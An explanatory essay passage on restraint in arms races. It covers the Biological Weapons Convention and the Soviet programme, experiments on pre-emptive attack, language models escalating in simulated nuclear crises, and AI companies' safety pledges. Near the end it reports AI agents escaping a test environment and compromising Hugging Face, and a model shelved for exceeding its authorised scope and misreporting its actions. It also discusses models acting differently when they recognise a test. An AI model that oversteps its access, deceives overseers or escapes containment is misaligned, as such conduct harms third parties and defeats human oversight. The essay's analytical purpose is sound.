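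Whether an activity is legal under the treaty depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The treaty does not list forbidden agents or permitted amounts, and it provides no inspectors. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) explains that members were supposed to police one another. A government that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or take its evidence to the UN Security Council, where Moscow has a veto.

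Britain proposed the treaty, and its draft included on-site verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The Soviet Union was refusing most kinds of inspection at the time, and inspectors would have had little to look for. Ward notes that a few kilograms of agent spread over a city could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and that a single room of equipment could produce that much. Almost all of that equipment has civilian uses. A state doesn't need a stockpile either, since it can take over a legitimate plant and grow large quantities of agent from starter cultures within days.

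### The American renunciation

The United States gave up biological weapons before there was a treaty and without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. On 25 November 1969 the Nixon administration announced the end of its offensive programme, and over the next few years it destroyed its stocks and converted the facilities.

Secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. The review suggests that American planners feared hostile poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb" to counter the American nuclear arsenal. By renouncing them, Nixon could give the misleading impression that they were not worth the effort. The review adds that the government was also being heavily criticized for using herbicides in Vietnam.

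### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from 1928. Leitenberg describes 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, run by three ministries and by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. Scientists there used the new techniques of molecular genetics to make pathogens hardier, more virulent and resistant to antibiotics. At least seven or eight plants, with a combined capacity of thousands of tons, were ready to start producing agents within a year of an order to prepare for war with the United States.

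By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, though the weapons in stock still used strains that had not been genetically modified. The medium bombers that would have carried these weapons could not reach the continental United States, except for Alaska. Leitenberg infers that the targets were Europe, NATO forces there, and China.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main laboratories, defected to Britain. His account showed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Politburo papers show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied it to George Bush and Margaret Thatcher. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many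 as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Internal documents published by the National Security Archive in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that the leadership debated how to maintain the cover-up.

Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the officers who ran it in their posts. That September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors. Its negotiators then dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Western aid did open the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, which turned to civilian work. Three military laboratories were still closed to foreign visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and no outsider could say whether or when the programme had ended.

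### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

The best chance to detect the violation earlier came in April 1979, when people in Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city.

In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the official account in the United States. They reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed all the deaths to eating infected meat. Several American scientists who heard them thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence. Some of them later went to Sverdlovsk and reported their findings in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994).

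Local officials told the investigators that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. The investigators reconstructed the outbreak from a list of compensated families, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with relatives, and identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients. During the first week of April, 57 of these patients had spent their days in a strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and another three lived there.

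Five victims from other parts of the city had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever again that month. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, the farthest about 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat could not plausibly have produced this pattern. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

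This evidence appeared only 15 years after the outbreak, although a leak that kills dozens of people is about as visible as a secret biological programme can get. Even proof of a leak would not have settled whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, because officials at the laboratory said they had been developing an anthrax vaccine, which the treaty allows.

### What Moscow believed about Washington

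Soviet leaders may have thought the Americans were cheating too, and for a time American agencies encouraged them to think so. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research since 1965. After the 1969 renunciation, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by mid-year, within months of the start of the Soviet expansion.

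In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas called the operation a horrendous mistake. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never stopped. But in 2014 Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision. He had interviewed former officials and scientists, and he found no reference to the operation in the Central Committee papers he had obtained.

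Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so what they omit is weak evidence about what leaders believed in 1971. Two other facts support Leitenberg's conclusion. The Soviet programme began when no other country had one, and it continued for two decades after 1971 although Soviet intelligence never found an American site where such work was going on.

### Restraint that costs little

A small example makes the two countries' decisions easier to compare. Suppose a secret biological programme has drawbacks totalling 2 units a year for a state, counting money, accidents and the risk of exposure. The weapons' value to the state may depend on whether its rival has them too.

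| Value of the weapons | If the rival has none | If the rival has them | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1.5 | Holds back whatever it believes |
| High only against an armed rival | 1 | 4 | Holds back if it trusts the rival enough |
| High | 4 | 5 | Arms, unless it expects to be caught and punished |

In the middle row, the state arms if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival is cheating. In the top row, the state holds back however likely it thinks cheating is, so restraint doesn't depend on trust or inspectors.

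The United States after 1969 looks like the top row. It could already threaten any attacker with nuclear destruction, and it had more to lose than most countries from the spread of cheap weapons of mass killing. When it discovered the Soviet programme, it protested and negotiated but did not rebuild its own. This suggests its restraint had never depended on Soviet compliance, although the Cold War was ending by then and the threat was shrinking.

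The American case barely counts as restraint if restraint means accepting a sacrifice. The United States gave up weapons that worked and the option of responding in kind to a biological attack, but if the review describes the planners' reasoning accurately, they expected the country to be better off as a result.

Nuclear arms alone cannot explain the difference, because the Soviet Union had thousands of them too. Its leaders, or at least the people who advised them, still saw a use for biological weapons in a major war. Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and the officials in charge of military industry. The evidence suggests that these people valued the weapons for their own sake, which puts them in the bottom row, rather than mainly fearing an American programme, which would put them in the middle row.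 If so, they would have kept the programme even if the United States had convincingly shown that it was complying.

A state that loses little by holding back also has little leverage over its rival. A strategy like GRIM deters cheating by threatening to arm in response, and Moscow had no reason to expect the United States to resume making weapons it did not want. Washington could have threatened other penalties, such as withholding aid or trade. But in 1990 and 1991 it was also negotiating with Gorbachev over German reunification and much larger arsenals.

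### The protocol that failed in 2001

The revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes revived interest in verification. In 1995 an Ad Hoc Group of member states began negotiating a protocol to the treaty, and in March 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise draft. Under the draft, governments would declare some of their biological facilities, inspectors would visit a selection of them, and members could request investigations of suspected violations. When the group met in July, more than 50 of about 55 participating states accepted the draft as the basis for a final agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support it even with changes.

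The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argued that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that their number and locations kept changing. Declarations would cover an almost random selection of these facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection. Most visits would be to countries unlikely to be violating the convention. Inspectors could also learn secrets about American defences against biological attack, or about pharmaceutical companies' production methods.

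Invented numbers show the force of the first objection. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities and declares 500, and inspectors visit 50 of the declared ones each year. If a secret programme occupies one facility at random, the chance of a visit is 0.5 percent a year. A programme on the Soviet scale, with 45 facilities, would have about a 20 percent chance of at least one visit. But if only one in five visits to these facilities exposed anything, the chance of detection would fall to about 4 percent. A careful violator could avoid the visits entirely by using only undeclared sites.

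These numbers don't apply to investigations of a specific suspicion, which inspectors could aim at a particular site or outbreak. Other governments thought partial verification was worth having. Australia said that no system could be perfect, but that the draft would make cheating harder and protected secrets well enough. The European Union disagreed that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen 2001) records these replies and harsher ones from China, Cuba and Iran.

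Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted the protocol to define key terms and set quantities of pathogens that a laboratory could hold without suspicion, which Ward believes would have given illegal work legal cover. Russia also opposed investigations of unusual disease outbreaks, which might have exposed the cause of the one at Sverdlovsk. Its delegation still blamed that outbreak on tainted meat. It also proposed excluding evidence from defectors, who had done more than anyone to reveal the Soviet programme.

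China joined Russia in opposing investigations of outbreaks. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds. Iran and other developing countries wanted an end to Western export controls on biological equipment, which they considered discriminatory and a breach of the treaty's promise of peaceful cooperation. In May 2001 China, Iran and Pakistan were among the countries that asked to set Tóth's draft aside and return to the earlier text, with its unresolved disputes.

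By July, however, Iran and Cuba had said that they were ready to work from Tóth's draft. Some delegates told Rissanen that countries might have endorsed it to win easy political credit, knowing that the Americans were about to reject it. After the American rejection, they never had to show whether they meant it. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, said that it would have embraced the protocol, as Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

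The other countries chose not to continue without the United States, which had the world's largest biotechnology industry. Diplomats expected Russia and China to stay out if the United States did, which would have left the remaining members inspecting only each other.

Members of the convention are discussing verification again, but there is still no inspection system. A working group has spent four years preparing recommendations on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, for a review conference in 2027. It had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress mainly on a body to review new science and technology, while members remained deeply divided over export controls, as in 2001. In December the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the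 group that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### Whether the ban worked as a norm

Guterres also said the treaty had helped to prevent a biological catastrophe for more than 50 years. On this view, the treaty's main achievement was to make biological weapons disreputable. Membership is nearly universal, and the Soviet Union lied about its programme for decades instead of defending it as a right. It had to hide the programme behind a civilian front organization, and the treaty gave Western governments a legal basis for demanding that the programme end.

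However, the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union had biological weapons throughout the 1980s but did not use them against Europe or China. The American renunciation cannot be credited to the treaty either, because it came first. Ward adds that during the 1990s the United States suspected Russia, China and Iran of violations, even as all three were helping to negotiate the protocol.

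A norm could still have influenced undecided states. In the example above, if disgrace and the burden of secrecy raise the cost of a programme from 2 to 3, a state in the middle row arms only if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is above two thirds, rather than above one third. States in the bottom row still arm. The clearest evidence that the norm worked would come from a government that wanted biological weapons, expected to get away with having them, and held back because of the treaty. Neither superpower did this, and a government that quietly decided against a programme may have left few records of why.

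Accusations that no one can settle can weaken such a norm, because they make cheating by others seem more likely. From 1949 until the late 1980s, Moscow falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons. In October 2026 a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that Moscow was still waiting for American answers about alleged military biological work in Ukraine, RT reported in *МИД* (2026). The treaty has no inspectorate to investigate the charge.

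## Experiments with people and with language models

Governments that hold back rarely leave a clear record of why. In an experiment, researchers can set the payoffs, change one feature of a rivalry at a time and count how many people still arm. The setting is less realistic, since the rivals are usually students playing for a few pounds. Researchers have recently put language models in the same position. These studies use more elaborate scenarios and raise different doubts.

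### Striking first out of fear

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed a game in which nobody can make money by attacking. Two strangers sit in separate compartments with 1,500 yen each, and for 60 seconds either can press a button. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, destroys 1,000 yen of the other's money and disables the other's button. If neither presses, both keep all their money.

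People might press out of spite, to leave the other person worse off, or out of fear that the other will press first. To tell these motives apart, the experimenters ran a version in which only one of the two could press. That person had nothing to fear, and only one of 26 pressed. When both could press, almost half did, according to a follow-up study, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017).

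The fear was reasonable. Let p be the chance that the other person presses, and suppose that if both press, each is equally likely to be first. Holding back then loses 1,000p yen on average. Pressing loses 100 yen if the other holds back and an average of 550 yen if the other presses too, so it is the better choice when

1,000p > 100(1−p) + 550p,

that is, when p is above about 18 percent. Almost half of the subjects pressed, so anyone who expected the worst and pressed was making the right choice. The game is a stag hunt in which each side needs to be at least 82 percent sure of the other.

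The follow-up gave players less to fear by cutting the damage from an attack to 500 yen, which raised the threshold from 18 percent to a third. The 176 participants, students at Hokkaido University, each received 1,000 yen and played once, and 19.3 percent attacked. At that rate, attacking lost money on average. The lower attack rate fits the idea that people attack out of fear, but different people played the two versions, so the smaller damage may not be the only reason for the drop.

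Before the game, the experimenters sorted the students into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Students attacked members of the other group exactly as often as members of their own. The sample was large enough to detect a gap of about 20 percentage points, but could have missed a small one. Men attacked more often than women (30 percent versus 5 percent).

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either player could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost everything earned so far and earned much less from then on. GRIM could not deter an attack, because the victim could never strike back and the players had little relationship for an attack to end. Across four treatments, they found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it, and mutual trust considerably reduced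 hostility.

In these experiments, "fear" mostly means expecting an attack, not feeling afraid. Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, found that people playing a group version felt both intense fear and intense hope when they faced a potential threat. The threat did not change how often they struck first.

### The arms race game in a laboratory

Unlike these games, Baliga and Sjöström's arms race game rewards an attacker with money, because some leaders gain by arming even against a peaceful rival. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested it on 160 people at the University of Birmingham, with 40 in each of four versions. Each person played one round against an anonymous partner and chose between "X" and "Y". X meant arming, though the instructions never used the word "arming".

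Khan gave each person one of three costs of arming. The gain from being the only one armed was 5 points, and the loss from being the only one unarmed was 11. Each point was worth 50 pence. A tenth of the subjects had a cost of 3, so arming paid them more whatever their partner did. Two fifths had a cost of 5.1 and would do better by arming if they thought there was even a small chance that their partner would. The other half had a cost of 9 in two versions of the experiment and 8 in the other two. When it was 8, arming should in theory spread to everyone. In half of the versions, partners could also exchange free written messages before choosing.

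| Highest cost | Messages | Fewest who should arm in theory | How many armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | No | 20 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| 8 | No | 40 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| 9 | Yes | not applicable | 3 of 40 |
| 8 | Yes | not applicable | 3 of 40 |

Lowering the highest cost from 9 to 8 made no statistically significant difference. Khan suggests that the subjects could not follow the chain of beliefs about beliefs that makes arming spread. The chain here had only two links, from the first group to the second and from the second to the third, so this would count against the theory, which sometimes needs nine. But the test was also weak, because subjects may have followed the reasoning and not cared about the small gain from arming. If everyone with a lower cost armed, a subject with a cost of 8 could expect to gain only about 8 pence by arming too, while a subject with a cost of 9 could expect to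 lose about 42 pence.

Messages had a far larger effect and seem to have reduced arming for gain as well as arming out of fear. If the computer assigned costs in the stated proportions, four people in each version had a cost of 3 and would have earned at least £1 more by arming. Yet only three people armed, counting those with other costs, so at least one of the four in each version gave up the extra money.

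Baliga and Sjöström's theory does not explain this success. In their arrangement, fairly tough players call themselves hawks, but with Khan's payoffs those players would have earned more by calling themselves doves and then arming. More likely, people promised to choose Y and kept their word. Keeping it put at most a few pounds at risk, since subjects earned an average of £7.10 from the game. It is hard to know how many would have kept their promise if a year's income or a war had been at stake.

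Khan also tested Baliga and Sjöström's claim that a third party can provoke conflict. In some versions of the experiment, more people chose the aggressive option after an outsider's recommendation, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Some subjects may have ignored the outsider.

A rival that expects to grow weaker, as Moltke did in 1914, may also have a reason to strike. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had pairs bargain in two stages, and the odds in a fight shifted towards the rising side between the stages. In each stage the rising side made an offer, and the declining side accepted it or fought. The declining side started fewer wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising side could commit itself. Communication and repeated play also reduced fighting. McBride and Skaperdas, by contrast, found that subjects fought more when the future mattered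 more, so repetition does not favour peace in every game.

These treatments addressed different motives. Removing the rival's ability to strike nearly eliminated attacks in the pre-emptive strike game, but it would not stop a subject in Khan's game who profits from arming against a peaceful partner. A commitment by the rising side addresses the declining side's worry about the terms it will face later, which assurances about present intentions cannot settle. Free talk reduced aggression in both Khan's game and the preventive war game, but the subjects in both had little to lose by being honest.

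### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues reported that several language models tended to escalate in simplified military scenarios. In another experiment that year, models acted significantly more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and were easily swayed by how the scenario was presented. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

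In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated longer crises with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intended action (its signal) and then privately chose its actual one. It had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more aggressive action usually gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggressiveness, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear actions also carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made them more severe than the model had chosen.

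Signals matched actions about 70 percent of the time. Nine games had no deadline in their scenario and 12 did, and the deadline made a large difference for GPT-5.2. The wins below exclude games where a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Signals that matched actions | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
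| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Claude became less reliable as the stakes rose, which the averages don't show. It did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when its actions were mild. At higher levels, its actions went beyond what it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. A rival that judged it by its record in small matters would have been wrong when the stakes were high. This is a problem for building cooperation through a series of small exchanges, an idea Jervis discusses, because a good record in small exchanges may not carry over to a large one.

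GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem. In games without a deadline, it signalled restraint and followed through. Its rivals rated it highly credible and escalated against it because they predicted it would not respond. As in a prisoner's dilemma, a rival that could count on GPT-5.2's restraint could expect to do best by arming. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns, although one slowly lost territory. In a different scenario, two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Each model played only one such game against itself, so this comparison is mostly anecdotal.

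GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Payne suggests that training on human ratings had given it a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute bar, and that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this threshold. Another possible explanation, from game theory, is that a known last round leaves no future rounds to make restraint worthwhile. The experiment can't separate these explanations, or even show that the deadline caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two games, both times because an accident had pushed a less extreme choice to that level. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

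Threats rarely worked, with opponents stepping back after only a quarter of 268 nuclear-level actions. No model picked any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and wonders whether training has made models unable to give in or they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The game's rules may provide a less alarming explanation. Territory went to the side that escalated more, so conceding made a losing position worse, and no reward for peace offset this. Because each side's gains were the other's losses, there was almost no room for mutual restraint.

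The game also did not test whether peaceful signals can produce restraint. Under its detailed rules, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted, although another passage in the paper describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn. Under the detailed rules, Payne's models could use signals only to build a reputation for later turns, whereas Khan's subjects could agree on something before choosing.

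Some of the models' reasoning may also have come from their instructions. These described one leader's style as "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini later used the same phrase to explain its own cunning. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under identical instructions and kept their styles when they switched sides. This is good evidence that the instructions did not determine the results, but it doesn't show that the models would behave this way without a Cold War story. Payne also acknowledges that their training texts include much strategic writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

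### The same dilemmas in hundreds of stories

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced long crises with a larger number of short cases. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each built on a simple two-player game. In one story, a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or accelerate, while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended acceleration.

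Each of 15 models answered every story twice, once from each side, with no contact between the two sides. The models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 61 percent of all stories and in 47 percent of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas. Those 490 stories range from weapons to clinical trials, so the 47 percent figure covers more than arms races.

The researchers also gave 14 of the models the same games as bare tables of payoffs. The results for six of them show how often both sides cooperated:

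| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, as a story | Prisoner's dilemma, numbers only | Stag hunt, as a story | Stag hunt, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 84% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 31% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 85% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 0% | 26% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 20% | 37% |

Comparing the two games helps separate fear from gain, because only the prisoner's dilemma rewards cheating a partner that cooperates. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in most stag hunts and few prisoner's dilemmas, as expected of a player that trusts its partner but cheats when it would gain by it. Grok and DeepSeek seldom cooperated in either game. GPT-5.2 cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, which neither fear nor gain explains, since the incentives against cooperating are stronger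 in the prisoner's dilemma.

The story mattered more than the choice of model. With numbers only, 12 of the 14 models practically stopped cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, including Claude Opus 4.5, which had cooperated in almost every story. Even keeping the story and adding the payoffs to it lowered the rate of the best joint outcome by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. (Chicken is a game in which each side wants the other to back down, but a clash is the worst outcome for both.)

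Even if the models are only responding to moral language in the stories, real decisions also come with a context, and ignoring the harm done by autonomous weapons would not make a model a better adviser. The practical worry is that a government could get opposite advice from the same model depending on whether it described its problem in words or in a spreadsheet.

The 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 also depends on its being paired with another Claude Opus 4.5. When Cobben and colleagues paired its answers with those of the other models, its rate of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 44 percentage points. Its own answers were the same, but many of the other models cheated.

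Models may behave better when they recognize a test. Cobben and colleagues had another model check 2,666 records of the tested models' reasoning for signs of such recognition, and it flagged nine. This is only partly reassuring, because a model might recognize a test without writing that down, and for half of the ten models checked, only summaries of the reasoning were available. Most of the tests also asked for a single piece of advice on someone else's behalf, so the results may not predict well what a model would do as an agent with its own access to weapons or networks.

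### Promises without proof

Cobben and colleagues then added a sentence or two to the stories for six of the models. In one version, the other side sent a private, non-binding message about what it intended to do. This resembles the problem of a rival that can promise restraint but cannot prove it, except that the researchers wrote the message and the model could not reply. Other versions put the rival under a binding contract, threatened both sides with penalties, offered the model a payment, or had a neutral mediator recommend an action.

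All five additions improved the average result across the six games. The contract helped least, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 3 percentage points. The mediator helped most, raising it by 31, even though it bound no one. The contract bound the rival, which removed the risk that the rival would cheat but left the model free to cheat a rival that could not respond. The mediator told the model directly to choose the action that was best for both, and models trained to follow instructions may simply have complied. Two hostile governments would first have to find a mediator that both were willing to obey.

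In Chicken, models often pressed ahead when a message said that the other side would back down. Both sides received the same assurance, so clashes, in which both sides press ahead, rose from 6 percent of cases to 26 percent. When a contract replaced the message, clashes rose to 38 percent.

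## Pledges by AI companies to slow down or stop

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have repeatedly promised to hold back under certain conditions, without a mediator or binding contract. The best-known promises come from Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Each can win customers and investors by releasing a better model first. Rivals can test a company's released models but cannot see what it is training.

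### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. The policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The pause also covered deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

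Anthropic ran the tests that would trigger a pause and could also rewrite the policy. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records several revisions. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, saying, for example, that very frequent evaluations had left its staff too little time to improve them. But a rival who relied on the 2023 text would have been wrong about which commitments still applied.

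On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause in version 3.0 of its safety policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore withdrew the pledge before keeping it had required a long and costly pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that a board member described the change as no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

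Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in the announcement. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Some safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness.

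Whether the reversal was right depends largely on how a pause would affect the danger from other companies' models. A pause removes the danger from the company's own models, so it makes the world less safe only if it increases the danger from rivals' models by a larger amount. Anthropic gave reasons to think this could happen but estimated neither amount. Any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, and if all of them do, none will pause.

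### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The commitments concern "highly capable" models, which it defines roughly as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
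| Every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that strong argument | To delay until its own protection matches or exceeds theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when restraint is hardest. The second is also easy to escape because it requires strong evidence about every competitor. If there are four competitors, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of providing that evidence, all four will do so only 41 percent of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. It had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

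Earlier policies had contained similar clauses. A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would have to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, also from 2025, noted that the company's adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

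These clauses make a promise easier to keep, and so more credible, but they also let the least careful company lower the standard for the others. A company that would never lower its standards first may still do so after a rival has. Arming spreads from type to type in the same way in Baliga and Sjöström's model. OpenAI's requirement of a public announcement helps a little, because rivals would know that the standard had changed and why.

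### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope of what it was authorized to do and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

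OpenAI had planned to use GPT-6.1 Astra in both ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. Shelving it therefore counts as restraint, though the sacrifice was limited. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in a newsletter, *AI #195*. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

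OpenAI had also paused parts of its own work on new models after its agents escaped their test environment in August and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Outsiders could not measure that cost or confirm exactly which work had stopped.

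### Whether the pledges changed behaviour

Anthropic believes its policy changed what it and others did. To comply with the policy, it built increasingly accurate filters to block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped inform those rules.

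Critics focus on what happened when keeping the promise might have become expensive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some conclude that AI companies' safety promises are worthless, and many expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

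Both sides can be right, because they mean safeguards with different costs. Anthropic says it was able to introduce the third level of safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost. In that situation, a written deadline can matter a great deal, because it makes an organization finish work it is willing to do but might otherwise postpone. The same document might not hold back a company that expected to lose its place in the market as a result. The spread of similar policies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced the same public concern about AI in 2023 and might have written something similar anyway.

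OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show that a company can stop alone, at least briefly, while its rivals carry on. This counts against the suggestion that no single company can slow down without regulation, which Semafor attributes to the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But OpenAI acted in one case after its own agents had attacked another company, and in the other after a model had failed its tests. Neither case shows whether a danger that was still hypothetical would lead it to hold back a model that seemed to work well.

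### A limit on perplexity

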